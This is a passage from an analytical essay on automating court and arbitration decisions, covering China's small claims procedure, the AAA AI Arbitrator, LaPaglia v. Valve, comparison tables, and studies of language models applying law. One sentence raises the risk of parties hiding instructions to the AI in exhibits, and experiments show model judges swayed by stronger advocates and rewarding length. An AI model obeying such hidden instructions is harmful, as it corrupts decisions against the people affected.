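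Small claims are also the easiest cases to automate, because they involve modest sums, standard contracts and relatively clear facts. In its first months, Shenzhen's system was already in use for 95% of civil, commercial and administrative cases, presumably including many small claims. For those claims, China's design is nearly the reverse of the one Vos proposed. A human judge decides the case first, with a machine's assistance, and the parties have no ordinary appeal to another human.

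The lack of an appeal was meant to reduce the workload of the appeal courts, according to China Justice Observer. It has nothing to do with AI. The limit used to be 30% of the average wage, according to the law firm CMS, and a 2021 amendment raised it to half. But the higher limit removed the appeal from more cases just before it became practical to draft with language models.

The law does keep some difficult cases out of the procedure. It excludes cases in which the court can't locate one of the parties, which protects a debtor who has moved and never received the claim. It also excludes cases that involve a counterclaim or need an expert valuation. If the landlord counterclaimed over the carpet, or the court needed an expert to value it, the tenant would regain her right to appeal.

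Either side can challenge the use of the small claims procedure, but only before the hearing begins. The same court decides whether the challenge is justified, so a party cannot opt out simply by refusing. The Dongguan notice includes boxes for agreeing or disagreeing and a space for reasons.

### After a final judgment

Someone who loses a small claim can still apply for a retrial, usually within six months. The court must grant one if the applicant proves one of 13 grounds, including important new evidence, forged evidence, a wrong application of the law, or a judgment against a person who never received a summons. The use of a language model is not in itself a ground, but the woman could argue that the judge had applied the law on interest wrongly.

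An application for retrial is harder to use than an appeal. She has to show that something went wrong, and the court has three months to decide whether to reopen the case. The bank can enforce the judgment in the meantime. The court normally suspends enforcement only if it decides to hold a retrial, which a new panel of judges then hears.

If the court refuses or doesn't answer in time, she can turn to the prosecutors, who in China also supervise civil judgments. They have three months to decide whether to lodge a protest, which forces the court to retry the case. Courts heard 8,728 protests in 2025, across all types of case, and changed 3,992 judgments, or 46%. But prosecutors choose which cases to take up, and few of the more than 21 million first-instance cases that the courts receive each year reach this stage.

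A bank can also skip the lawsuit and apply for an order for payment. Unlike in Germany, the court must examine the creditor's facts and evidence before issuing the order. The debtor then has 15 days to pay or object in writing. If the court finds the objection justified, the order lapses and the case normally becomes a lawsuit. Objecting is slightly harder than in Germany because the court reviews the objection, but the debtor gets a check on the claim without having to ask for it.

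Chinese appeal courts dealt with about 1.84 million cases in 2025, 2.4% fewer than in 2024, and petitions and applications for retrial fell by 10.2%, to 363,100. The Supreme People's Court's work report treats these declines as evidence that courts are settling more disputes properly the first time. It also says that regions testing the national platform have lower appeal rates than the country as a whole, but it doesn't show whether their rates were already lower before the test.

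Luo would expect appeals to fall for a less encouraging reason, which is that losers may see little point in appealing. If the first judgment already matches what the software recommends, an appeal judge who searches the same database will probably find the same cases. Moving cases into the small claims procedure, which allows no appeal, would also reduce the number of appeals, whatever the losers thought of the result. The work report does not give separate figures for small claims, so readers cannot tell how many people accepted the judgment and how many had no right to appeal.

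## AI arbitrators in the United States

In arbitration, which e-Court also used, a private arbitrator takes the place of a court. The arbitrator's ruling, called an award, binds both sides, and an American court will enforce it after very little checking.

The American Arbitration Association launched an "AI Arbitrator" on 3 November 2025. According to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), it was for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. A human arbitrator has to sign every award, so despite the product's name, this is human sign-off rather than a machine ruling. The makers of Arbitrus, another American product, propose to leave the human out.

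### A dispute about late windows

Suppose a subcontractor fits the windows in an office building and says the main contractor still owes her $40,000. He says she finished three weeks late. Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), she pays $2,500 to file her claim, which covers the association's fees and the human arbitrator's pay. The contractor has 10 business days to agree to the AI procedure. If he refuses, she gets the $2,500 back. If their contract provides for arbitration with the association, the case then moves to the association's ordinary procedure.

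If the contractor agrees, the two sides take turns uploading their arguments, evidence and legal sources, and there is no hearing. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that allowing only documents excludes cases that depend on a witness's credibility. The two sides may still disagree about facts. For example, the subcontractor may have an email saying the building wasn't ready for her, while the contractor may have a site diary saying it was.

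The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal sources, and that side confirms or corrects the result. It then summarises the whole case, with a timeline and a list of the main issues, and both sides can comment on this summary for the human arbitrator. If the software had overlooked the email about the building, the subcontractor could point this out before anyone decided anything, a chance that few courts offer.

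According to *AI Arbitrator*, the American Arbitration Association's web page for the product, the human arbitrator edits the software's account of the key issues. The software analyses each issue, the arbitrator gives feedback, and the software drafts an award, which the arbitrator can approve, edit or rewrite. The subcontractor and the contractor see none of this work and receive only the signed award. Under Schwartz's plan for an agentic referee in California, by contrast, both sides would read the machine's proposed ruling and object to the parts they thought wrong.

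The software also selects the human arbitrator from the association's roster. Either party can object, for instance because the arbitrator has worked for the other side. The association then removes the arbitrator, and the software appoints another.

### What the signature covers

Under the rules, the parties consent to a "preliminary decision" by the AI. According to the web page, the AI makes no decisions and only the human arbitrator decides the case. Both descriptions fit a procedure in which the arbitrator can change anything in the draft, but they suggest different amounts of work for the arbitrator.

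The arbitrator normally has only five business days after the deadline for the parties' comments to issue the award. At an illustrative rate of $500 an hour, the whole filing fee would pay for only five hours of the arbitrator's time, even if the association kept none of it. That may be plenty for a few invoices and a site diary, but it would be tight for a large file.

It is useful that the arbitrator must respond to the key issues before moving on to the sums, because this gives the arbitrator a reason to think about the dispute before a complete draft exists. The American Arbitration Association's *Release Notes* of July 2026 say that a fault had allowed arbitrators to skip this step, and that the association had fixed it. The notes also list remaining faults, including one that could sometimes make a page of case highlights wrongly indicate that the claimant had submitted no position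 statement. The association asks users who notice this to contact it so that it can confirm the arbitrator has everything. The statement would still be in the file, but an arbitrator who trusts the highlights page may not look for it there.

The American Arbitration Association tested the software against completed cases before the launch, according to its slides *Practical Exposure to AI* (2026). The benchmark was "human parity", meaning the software should do about as well as a person. The slides include no accuracy figure. Comparing the software's results with old awards also measures agreement with earlier arbitrators, who may have been wrong. If they tended to award contractors too much for delays, software that matched them perfectly would also award too much, at the subcontractor's expense.

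Since the launch, the association has used the arbitrators' edits to monitor the software, so it should know how much of each draft they change. That figure would be worth publishing but hard to interpret, because arbitrators who changed almost nothing might have had excellent drafts or might not have read them carefully.

### Thirty days, or nine weeks

Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the association says the AI Arbitrator can cut a case from 60 to 75 days down to 30 to 45. That would be a reduction of 40% to 50%. On its web page, the association claims a saving of only 20% to 25%.

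The deadlines in the rules look more like the old timetable. The contractor has 10 business days to respond, the subcontractor has 10 to submit her case, the contractor has 10 to answer it, and the subcontractor has 10 to reply. With five days for the award, that makes nine weeks, plus the time for comments on the summaries. A counterclaim adds another 10 business days, and each party can ask for five more per submission. Each deadline runs from the completion of the previous stage, so the case can finish in 30 days, but only if the parties file early. Much of the saving therefore depends on how quickly they do so, which the software can help with but not control.

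The figures also seem to predate the results they are attributed to. A leaflet by the American Arbitration Association (2025), dated almost a month before the launch, already gave a time saving of 20% to 25% and a cost saving of at least 35%. The web page now attributes these numbers to "early results", but the AI Arbitrator had not produced an award by March 2026, according to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Later cases may have confirmed the estimates, though they would be unlikely to produce the same figures.

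Quinn Emanuel attributes the slow start partly to the rule that both sides must agree to use the AI arbitrator, either before or after a dispute arises. A contractor who hasn't paid may see little benefit in a faster award. Lawyers may also prefer that other lawyers' clients try it first. To reduce this reluctance, the American Arbitration Association offers a Resolution Simulator, which gives one party a non-binding prediction based on its own documents. The association's June 2026 article, *The AAA® AI Arbitrator*, warns readers not to confuse the simulator with the AI arbitrator.

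By December 2026, the association had opened the AI Arbitrator to commercial disputes as well as construction. In July the platform took only claims for money and did not offer binding arbitration in California. The web page lists the product's five prizes and one nomination, but not how many cases it has handled. Until the association publishes that number, the AI Arbitrator is better evidence of what a cautious institution is willing to build than of how well the design works.

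The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke calls the product "less a radical departure than a pragmatic iteration", which seems right. Arbitrators could already ask assistants to summarise documents, and the association now has a language model do similar work under published rules. The larger change is that the model also drafts the decision.

### Arbitration by machine alone

Arbitrus's makers go further and propose that the machine decide the case and issue the award by itself, for a flat price.

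A flat price appeals to the subcontractor. A human arbitrator who charges by the hour costs more when the other side sends more documents, so the richer party can make the case expensive. Software can process another 200 pages for very little. Knowing the price before filing would also help her decide whether the claim was worth bringing.

A test by the makers could show that the software reaches sensible results on the cases they chose, but not how it would cope with parties trying to win. Once people know that a machine will read their documents, some will write for the machine, and a few may hide instructions to it in their exhibits, a risk that Shenzhen's guide raises. Old cases and practice cases contain little of this. If the test used published disputes, the model might have been trained on them. Even if the software's answers matched those of lawyers, the test would not show whether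 the losing side would accept the award and pay.

Whether a US court would enforce an AI arbitrator's award is uncertain, and testing the software can't settle the question. The Federal Arbitration Act, the 1925 statute that governs most American arbitration, requires courts to enforce arbitration agreements according to their terms. If two companies agree in writing to let software decide, a court should arguably hold them to it. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg Government that enforcement would be questionable if no human signed off on the award, and that Congress was not thinking about robot arbitrators in 1925. The loser can ignore an award that no court will enforce, so this uncertainty could cost a party more than it saved on the arbitrator's fee.

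The association has a human arbitrator sign the award, which largely avoids this problem. This step also makes the procedure slower and more expensive than Arbitrus's, and how well it protects the parties depends on how carefully the arbitrator reads before signing.

### What a court can undo

Suppose the signed award deducts $15,000 from the subcontractor's claim because of the delay. The contract allowed the contractor to make such a deduction only if he had warned her in writing, and he hadn't. The subcontractor will probably still lose the $15,000, even though the arbitrator misapplied the contract.

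Under the association's rules, she can't appeal to a second arbitrator, and the first can't revisit the decision. She can only ask, within 10 business days, for the correction of clerical, typographical or calculation errors. The arbitrator could fix the award if, for example, it had added 15,000 and 12,000 and made 37,000.

A court can set the award aside under the Federal Arbitration Act, but only on narrow grounds:

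- somebody obtained the award by corruption, fraud or other improper means;
- the arbitrator was evidently biased or corrupt;
- the arbitrator was guilty of misconduct, such as refusing to hear important evidence;
- the arbitrator exceeded the powers that the parties had given, or used them so badly that there was no definite award.

A mistake of law is not on the list of grounds for setting aside an award. Some American courts have also been willing to set aside an award if the arbitrator knew the law and ignored it, which lawyers call "manifest disregard". According to *ADR Articles*, a practitioner's blog, the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, has rejected this as a separate ground. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and other western states, still considers a similar ground, but parties rarely succeed on it. The law firm Perkins Coie describes a case in which an arbitrator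 awarded legal fees without separating out work on counterclaims, although the parties had agreed to pay their own fees for that work. The judges accepted that the factual error had determined the outcome on that point, but they upheld the award because the error did not meet the second part of their test, which concerns how obvious the fact was.

This is less than the tenant would get from judicial review in England, where a court can at least quash a decision that misstates the law. Review is limited because people choose arbitration partly to finish a dispute quickly, and a full appeal would make the arbitrator's award the first round of a lawsuit. Companies with lawyers can weigh that trade-off. But machine rulings with an appeal to a human judge require a judge who has the power to correct the machine's mistakes.

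Parties can't easily create a right of appeal to a judge by contract. In *Hall Street Associates v. Mattel* (2008), a landlord and a commercial tenant had agreed that a court could overturn their arbitrator's award for errors of law. The US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act's grounds for overturning an award were exclusive, so parties could not add to them by agreement. Two builders who wanted a full appeal from a machine's award to a federal judge would face the same obstacle, though they could agree on an appeal to another arbitrator.

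Alternatively, the AI rules let the parties choose a non-binding award at the start of the case. If the subcontractor disagrees with the award, she can pursue her claim elsewhere, and neither side may cite the award as evidence there. This works much like an objection, except that she doesn't have to file one. But the contractor can ignore the award too, and she will then have spent $2,500 on an award she can't enforce. Until the July release, the choice was easy to overlook because a fault in the filing form selected a binding award by default. Users now have to choose between binding and non-binding.

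### LaPaglia v. Valve

The first American case about an arbitrator's alleged use of AI involved a customer of Valve, the company that runs the Steam video game store. The customer, LaPaglia, had brought claims against Valve before an arbitrator of the American Arbitration Association. The arbitrator heard them together with those of 22 other people and ruled for Valve in January 2025.

That April, LaPaglia asked a federal court in California to set the award aside. He argued that the arbitrator had "outsourced his adjudicative role" to AI and had combined the claims without everyone's consent, which the contract required. *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award*, a summary by the Silicon Valley arbitration centre SVAMC, sets out the allegations. The award mentioned facts that were not in the record, including some about the games platform Roblox and a cloud partnership between Sony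 and Microsoft. The arbitrator had issued 29 pages 15 days after the last written arguments, over Christmas and New Year. He had mentioned using ChatGPT for writing in the past, and he wanted to finish before a trip. LaPaglia's side had also asked ChatGPT whether a person or an AI wrote the award, and it answered that an AI probably had.

The last item is almost worthless as evidence, since ChatGPT can't reliably recognise machine-written text. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) called the claim "iffy" partly for that reason. The speed also proves little, because an experienced arbitrator can write two pages a day, even at Christmas. The facts from outside the record are more troubling because a language model could easily have supplied them, though so could an arbitrator who reads about video games. LaPaglia would have had grounds to complain about those facts whoever introduced them.

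The court dismissed the petition in December 2025 without deciding any of this, because it lacked jurisdiction. The case raised no question of federal law, and the amount at stake did not reach the $75,000 that a federal court requires in a dispute between citizens of different states. The claimant in such a case generally has to try a state court instead. Most of the disputes that people want to give to machines are worth far less than $75,000, so federal judges may seldom rule on how much an arbitrator can delegate.

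Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* reports that a Canadian court has since gone further, setting aside an award because the arbitrator had relied too much on AI, in an apparently novel decision. The article raises the question of how anyone would detect such reliance in an award without glaring errors. Even glaring errors might not be enough to set aside an award in the United States. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg Government he doubted that an invented citation alone would justify doing so.

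The subcontractor would find it harder than LaPaglia to challenge her award. She agreed to let the software draft it, so she can't object that it did. She could argue that the human arbitrator exceeded his powers by signing without the review promised in the rules. But she never saw the draft, so she can't compare it with the award. The rules also bar her from calling the arbitrator or the association's staff to testify. She can request copies of the case documents, but the association decides which are confidential. A human signature of this kind mainly protects parties who trust the arbitrator.

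### Two companies that choose together

Consent is strongest when two businesses choose the AI procedure after a dispute has arisen, because each then knows what the dispute is about, how much is at stake and whether the documents cover all the relevant facts. A subcontractor, for example, can reject the procedure if her best evidence is the testimony of a foreman who saw the contractor's crew blocking the windows. The rules appear to require the respondent's actual agreement, so a contractor who ignored an email would not be treated as having consented.

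Consent to the AI Arbitrator is weaker when it is given before a dispute arises. A large contractor could name the AI Arbitrator in every subcontract, and a small window firm would probably sign to get the job. Quinn Emanuel wonders whether some companies will start writing clauses that require a human arbitrator. The rules let a respondent decline the AI procedure after a claim arrives, which helps the window firm if the contractor brings the claim. It is less clear whether the firm could still decline if the contract had already named the AI Arbitrator, because agreeing to the AI Arbitrator also means agreeing to its rules.

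If the parties have an arbitration clause, a party who refuses the AI arbitrator gets a human arbitrator under the ordinary rules, not a judge. This choice is useful, but the human arbitrator's award is as hard to overturn as the AI's.

### Customers and employees

The association expects to extend the tool to consumer and employment cases, according to Bloomberg Government. Some construction disputes may already involve homeowners, since the filing form now includes a question about whether a party is a homeowner.

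Customers usually agree to arbitration by clicking to accept a company's terms, and American courts routinely enforce such clauses under the Federal Arbitration Act. Dutch insurers used standard terms in much the same way to bring customers before e-Court, though those customers had a month to choose a state court instead. If an American phone contract named an AI arbitrator, the company could argue that the customer had consented to that too, although in practice the customer would only have meant to get a phone.

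The association can prevent this through its own rules. Its May 2025 consumer rules require businesses to register their arbitration clauses. *AAA Implements New Arbitration Rules and Mediation Procedures*, by Cole, Melcher and Lawton, explains that the association will refuse to administer a case if the business won't waive terms that violate its fairness standards for consumers. The association could treat an AI clause in standard terms as such a violation, or keep the respondent's right to refuse and give claimants the same right. The protection would then depend on a private body that earns fees from the businesses it disciplines, and another provider could set laxer standards.

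A customer whose contract already requires arbitration, however, cannot take her dispute to a judge anyway. The AI procedure replaces a human arbitrator she didn't choose, and its summaries would let her check that her main point had been registered. If it also cost less, she might well prefer it. But she can express that preference only if someone asks her after the dispute has started and tells her what refusing would mean.

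The software's training data poses an added problem for employees. Lawyers who represent workers already think employment arbitration favours employers. If they are right, software that achieves "human parity" with past awards will favour employers too, and more consistently. Schmitz expects even more resistance in labour arbitration, where a ruling can decide whether somebody keeps a job.

On 29 January 2026 the California Senate approved a bill to stop arbitrators from delegating their decisions to generative AI, and sent it to the Assembly. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration could conflict with the Federal Arbitration Act, because the Supreme Court does not let states interfere with arbitration's fundamental attributes. He can imagine a state banning fully automated arbitration, or allowing it only under rules on fairness and transparency. Such a law's survival would depend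 on whether a human decision-maker is one of those attributes, a question that did not arise when the Act was passed in 1925.

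## How the schemes divide the work between machines and people

The table lists seven schemes that courts, tribunals or arbitration bodies have set up. The English scheme is in force but has no known cases, and e-Court stopped operating in 2018.

| Scheme | What the machine decides | What a person decides | If the defendant is silent | Route to a human | Does that human decide afresh? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
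| German payment order | Whether the form is complete and the claim is of a permitted type; it then issues the orders | Nothing, unless the debtor objects | The creditor can get an enforcement order, which becomes final | Free objection, within two weeks of each order | Yes |
| Estonian payment order | Deadlines and documents, and possibly the whole of an unopposed case | Officials run the procedure; how much they check is unclear | The court issues the order | Objection within 15 days; later, an appeal on narrow grounds | Yes after an objection, but not on the later appeal |
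| English automatic online conviction | That the defendant has accepted, which convicts her | Ministers fix the fine; the prosecutor sets costs and compensation | No automatic conviction; the case stays with a magistrate | Choosing a magistrate at the start, or applying to set the conviction aside | Yes at the start; later only if the result appears unjust |
| Dutch e-Court | The ruling, if the debtor had not responded | An arbitrator decided the other cases; a judge gave permission to enforce | The creditor won unless the claim seemed clearly unlawful or unfounded | Choosing a state court within a month, or responding to the claim | Yes before the ruling; afterwards a judge made only a summary check |
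| British Columbia's tribunal | Nothing in the dispute; it gives information and selects a form | A tribunal member decides | A member decides, generally assuming liability | Automatic; then a request to cancel a default decision, or judicial review | Not on judicial review |
| Shenzhen's drafting system | Which issues to highlight, and the wording of the draft | A judge decides the outcome and signs | A judge still decides | Automatic; then an appeal, except in small claims | Only on the points appealed |
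| American AI Arbitrator | A draft analysis and award | An arbitrator edits and signs | The case does not enter the AI procedure | Automatic; then a court, on narrow grounds | No |

Software decides cases on its own in Germany, did so at e-Court, and would do so under the English Act. Estonia may belong in this group, depending on how much its officials check. In all four, the defendant has admitted the claim or hasn't answered it. If she disputes it in time, a person decides. The schemes that handle contested cases, in British Columbia, Shenzhen and the United States, all require a person to make the decision or at least sign it.

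The schemes also differ in how the loser can challenge the result. The German debtor, whose case no person has judged, can get a fresh hearing by returning a form. The Canadian contractor and the American subcontractor each had a human decision, which a court will review only on limited grounds. That seems fair, because someone who has had one human decision has less need of another. e-Court's debtors fared worse, because software ruled on their debts and the only person who then had to look at the ruling was a judge making a summary check.

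### Cases that nobody contests

These seven schemes fully automate only cases that nobody contests, but seven is a small sample. eBay's automated handling of disputes is a possible exception outside the courts, because it covers cases where a buyer and seller disagree. However, its decisions lack the force of a court ruling, and many of those disputes presumably end because the two sides agree. Arbitrus would be a clearer exception if two companies used it and a court enforced the award.

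People still decide many undefended cases. In Los Angeles, a language model only makes recommendations on default judgments, and in British Columbia a tribunal member decides even when the respondent has ignored the claim.

Automation stops at contested cases more because of procedural law than because of the limits of software. If a German debtor doesn't respond, the law lets the creditor's claim stand without anyone checking whether it is true. A program from 1982 could handle such claims because it only had to record the legal effect of the debtor's silence, without weighing any evidence.

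A rule that gives machines the uncontested cases also gives them cases in which the defendant is silent only because he never learned of the claim. Suppose a man moves from Cologne to Leipzig, and an online shop claims 180 euros for shoes that he sent back. The court's letter goes to his old address, where his name is still on the letterbox. He would have contested the claim if he had known about it, but the file shows a delivery and no objection, so the software treats him like a customer who kept the shoes and has no defence.

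German courts can accept a late objection after such a mistake, and British Columbia's tribunal usually cancels the default decision. But the defendant can use these remedies only once he finds out about the order, perhaps from a bailiff. It would be better to check his address against the population register before sending anything, which software could do quickly. England's automatic conviction avoids the problem, because a defendant who never sees the notification can't accept it.

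### The size of the claim

Most of the proposals for machine rulings would start with small claims. The sum in dispute is easy to measure, and keeping it small limits the harm that a wrong ruling can do in a single case. But the sum is a poor guide to how hard a case is.

Suppose a gym sues a former member for 240 euros. She missed one monthly payment of 20 euros, and a clause in the contract made the whole year's fees due at once. If the clause is unfair, she may owe only 20 euros. The claim is small, but lawyers could argue for a day about whether the clause is fair. Under the European case law on unfair terms, a court may have to raise that question itself, however small the debt. By contrast, a wholesaler's claim for 200,000 euros against a restaurant chain is simple if the chain admits that it received the goods and hasn't paid.

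Germany's procedure, the most heavily used automated scheme, has no upper limit on the sum claimed, so it does not divide cases by value. Estonia's limit is 8,000 euros, but the court still cannot ignore a doubtful consumer loan of 500 euros.

A small error can matter more when a machine makes it. If 10,000 members signed the gym's contract, a program that wrongly accepted the clause would cost each of them up to 220 euros, or up to 2.2 million euros in all. Human judges would probably disagree about the clause, which is also unfair, but their disagreement would at least alert somebody to the problem. A value limit would therefore work better if it took account of how many similar claims the same company brings.

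### Reiling's four groups

Dory Reiling, a retired Dutch judge, sorts first-instance civil cases mainly by whether the court can predict the outcome from the information that arrives with the case. Reiling also considers whether the parties share information to find a result that suits them both or withhold it to win. In Reiling's Dutch figures, the four resulting groups are undefended claims and requests with no second party (about 41%), joint proposals (36%), settlements (12%) and live disputes that need a judgment (11%). These shares exclude bankruptcies, which follow a different course in the Netherlands.

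Reiling considers the first group the obvious one to automate. The same technology suits joint proposals, where the judge's role resembles a notary's. An online tool could also help the parties, such as a divorcing couple, write an agreement the court can approve. Negotiation software could help parties who might settle. For live disputes, Reiling recommends digital case files and search tools to support the judge, and does not suggest automating the decision.

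The disputes that need a judgment are only about a tenth of the cases but take up most of the judges' time, so automating the 41% would free far less of that time than the percentage suggests. Reiling, a retired judge, adds in *Courts and Artificial Intelligence* that Dutch courts already produce the rulings in routine cases largely automatically. The savings in those cases would come mostly from clerical work, such as typing in a claim that could have arrived as data.

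A joint proposal can need a human judge even when the ruling is predictable. A husband may have written the divorce agreement and pressed his wife to sign it. A program would approve it because the papers would show two signatures and terms within the legal limits. A judge might ask why she was giving up her share of the house, but might not, particularly in a routine case that arrives with dozens of others.

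The gym case poses a different problem. If gyms have nearly always won such claims, it may be because the members never answered. A model trained on those records could predict the next default judgment very accurately, but its prediction would not show whether the clause was lawful.

Reiling makes a related criticism of tools that predict court decisions, comparing them to weather forecasts. One tool reached 79% accuracy on cases at the European Court of Human Rights, but it worked from the court's finished judgments, in which the judges had already selected and described the facts to justify their decision. Those judgments are much more orderly than raw evidence such as a tenant's photographs and angry emails.

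Reiling also suggests that artificial intelligence could sort undefended cases into different streams. This sorting could determine who gets a judge, even though it sounds administrative. If a program puts the gym's claim in the routine stream, the member loses the judge, who is the person most likely to notice the clause. Courts that automate the sorting would need to check the routine stream regularly, for example by having a judge review a random sample of its cases.

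### Procedure, fact, law and discretion

A court can divide the tasks within each case between machines and people, instead of dividing up the cases themselves. In the deposit dispute, the court has to run the procedure, find out who stained the carpet, apply the rules on deposits, and perhaps use discretion in setting the landlord's deadline to pay. A machine might be good at some of these tasks and bad at others.

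Procedure is the easiest part to hand over to machines. Reiling helped design a digital system for Dutch commercial claims that two courts tested from 2016. When a lawyer filed a claim, the system created and numbered the case file and notified an administrator to check the filing and the fee, usually within ten seconds. Lawyers filed 3,792 cases before the pilot ended, and judges still decided them. But Reiling points out that in such a system the rules of procedure and the computer code become the same thing. A judge who wants to give a sick tenant another week may be unable to do so because the software doesn't allow it.

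Arithmetic is also usually safe to automate. But an official form in the United Kingdom that calculated what divorcing spouses could afford had a small error: it added debts to a person's assets instead of subtracting them. Reiling reports that the form produced wrong figures in 3,638 cases, during two periods between 2011 and 2015 that were more than two years apart. The parties, their lawyers and the judges could all have checked the sum, but nobody noticed the error for a long time, which suggests that human sign-off is a weak safeguard against such mistakes.

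Rule-based systems also depend on people who do their work in advance. Experts update the program behind British Columbia's Solution Explorer every three months, based on data about how people use it. Ministers would set the fine for an automatic conviction long before any passenger accepted it. So a person may have made the most important choice in a case that no person looks at.

Service of documents is harder to classify. Software can easily record that a letter went out on Monday and that the deadline expires in two weeks, but whether the defendant received the letter is a question of fact. A court that automates "procedure" but leaves "facts" to a judge would have to decide which category service belongs to, and in an undefended case nobody is there to raise the question.

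### Models that apply the law

Recent experiments suggest that language models can take over more of the legal reasoning than sceptics expected. In *Silicon Formalism*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5 a case that an earlier study had given to 61 American federal judges. A woman was severely injured while her friend was driving. A court had already valued her pain and other non-financial losses at $750,000, leaving only the question of which state's law applied. Nebraska law allowed the full amount, while Kansas law capped it at $250,000.

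The experiment varied which of two states the accident happened in, whether the injured woman or the driver was more sympathetic, and which of two approaches the court followed. Under Wyoming's fixed rule, the law of the place of the accident applied. Under South Dakota's looser standard, the court should choose the state with the most significant relationship to the case, which the designers expected to be the state where both people had lived.

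GPT-5 gave the expected answer in all 200 runs, while the judges did so in 52% of cases. Neither the model nor the judges measurably favoured the more sympathetic person. But the judges seem to have disliked the cap, since only 31% applied it, although the expected answer called for it in 46% of their cases.

The judges may have got fewer than half of their cases wrong. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's standard leaves room for other answers, so some judges may have used discretion they had. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks. But some judges also departed from Wyoming's rule, which leaves little room for discretion. The model's consistency is attractive for a person who wants to know in advance how the law will apply to her.

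Accuracy varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Pro also gave the expected answer every time, but GPT-4.1 and one of Meta's Llama models did so only half the time. GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota standard in every run and the Wyoming rule in none, apparently because it always applied the law of the shared home state. A court that tested it only on South Dakota cases would have found no errors. Companies have since released stronger models, so accuracy on questions like this is unlikely to be the main obstacle, but a court would still have to test the model on each type of case it handled.

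The experiment did not test fact-finding, because both the judges and GPT-5 received a finished set of facts. *Judge AI*, an earlier study by the same researchers, did not test it either, because it used an appeal in a war crimes case where the parties had agreed on the facts. The trial judgment in that case was so long that GPT-4o had to work from its own summary.

That study is more useful on discretion. Human judges had been more lenient towards a remorseful defendant, although the law gave them no reason to be. The researchers told GPT-4o to consider sympathy, to make it behave more like those judges. It mentioned the defendant's later work for reconciliation but dismissed it as irrelevant. They then asked it to decide as a legal realist, meaning a judge who lets moral and practical considerations outweigh a strict reading of the law. In the version of the case they tried, it still upheld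 the conviction every time and gave practical reasons for doing so.

Such strictness may be a virtue for a parking fine, but it is less welcome where the law calls for mercy or common sense, such as when deciding whether a debtor with two children can pay in instalments. A more recent model might follow the instruction better. But somebody would still have to decide how much mercy to ask for, and a judge who makes that choice for every case at once is acting more like a legislator.

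### Stronger arguments and unstable answers

In contested cases, each side tries to persuade the decision-maker, and this remains a difficulty even after the facts are settled. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested how much this affects the result, using 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which the human judges had disagreed. Four language models wrote 1,200 arguments as advocates, and 20 other set-ups, some of them the same model with different settings, acted as judges.

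Each advocate argued a randomly assigned side, so each should have won about half the time if only the merits of the cases had counted. But the stronger advocate in a pair won between 58% and 71% of the time on average, depending on which model was judging. The gap was larger when the strongest advocate faced the weakest. The strongest then won roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the cases with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, and about 90% with one version of DeepSeek.

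Some of this is appropriate, because judges should respond to good arguments and either answer was defensible in these cases. The experiment also can't show that people are harder to sway, because human judges didn't hear the same arguments. Suttle and Lillis warn that a model may look independent only because it can't tell a good argument from a bad one. Even so, a landlord who can afford better software to write his arguments might gain an advantage over the tenant that is unrelated to the merits of their dispute over the carpet.

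A smaller problem was that the models had to name the winner on the last line of their answer, and occasionally the name contradicted the reasoning above it. A human who signs the ruling would probably catch the mistake, but in a machine ruling the bailiff would enforce the last line.

Older models also gave inconsistent answers. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) put 500 hard questions from real cases to models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Even at the setting that should have produced the least variation, the models sometimes named a different winner when given the same question again. Companies have since replaced all of those models, and GPT-5's 200 matching answers show that newer ones can be very stable on a question with a clear answer. That result doesn't establish that they are stable on hard cases, but a court could easily test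 for this by running each case several times and sending it to a judge if the winner changed.

*LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025) gives a reason for caution about using a second model to check the first. It tested models on the exam for members of the Polish body that hears disputes over public contracts. They got 72% of the facts right on average, but less than 40% of the legal reasoning. The model that graded the answers gave too much credit for length and style, and occasionally came close to passing an answer with a fatal flaw. Newer models would probably do better as both candidates and examiners. But if two models both overrate fluent writing, the second is unlikely to catch the first one's most convincing mistakes.

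None of these experiments tested whether a model could work out who was telling the truth from the kind of material that people without lawyers send to a court. That is the main task in the deposit dispute, and there is much less evidence for giving it to a machine than for giving a machine questions of law.

### What data protection law allows

European law divides the work differently again. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An order that lets a bailiff seize someone's property clearly has legal effects.

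There are three exceptions, for decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, decisions to which she has explicitly consented, and decisions authorised by EU or national law that includes suitable safeguards. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give her own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

Article 22 would permit a machine to rule without a prior human decision if parliament authorised it and the right to appeal to a judge was a suitable safeguard. Germany's payment orders seem to fit this exception, since a statute provides for them and the debtor can send the case to a judge without giving reasons. An appeal that cost more than the debt would be much harder to defend as a safeguard.

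e-Court was in a weaker position. A clause in an insurer's standard terms is hardly explicit consent, and an insurer can sell health insurance without automated arbitration. The minister's concern about data protection was reasonable, although no court settled the point.

The regulation applies to courts as well as companies, but data protection authorities may not supervise courts acting in their judicial role. A debtor who thought a court's software violated Article 22 would have to raise this with the courts themselves.

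The European Court of Justice made the article stricter in December 2023, in the *SCHUFA* case (C-634/21). A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled the other way, neither company would have had to answer for the automated part.

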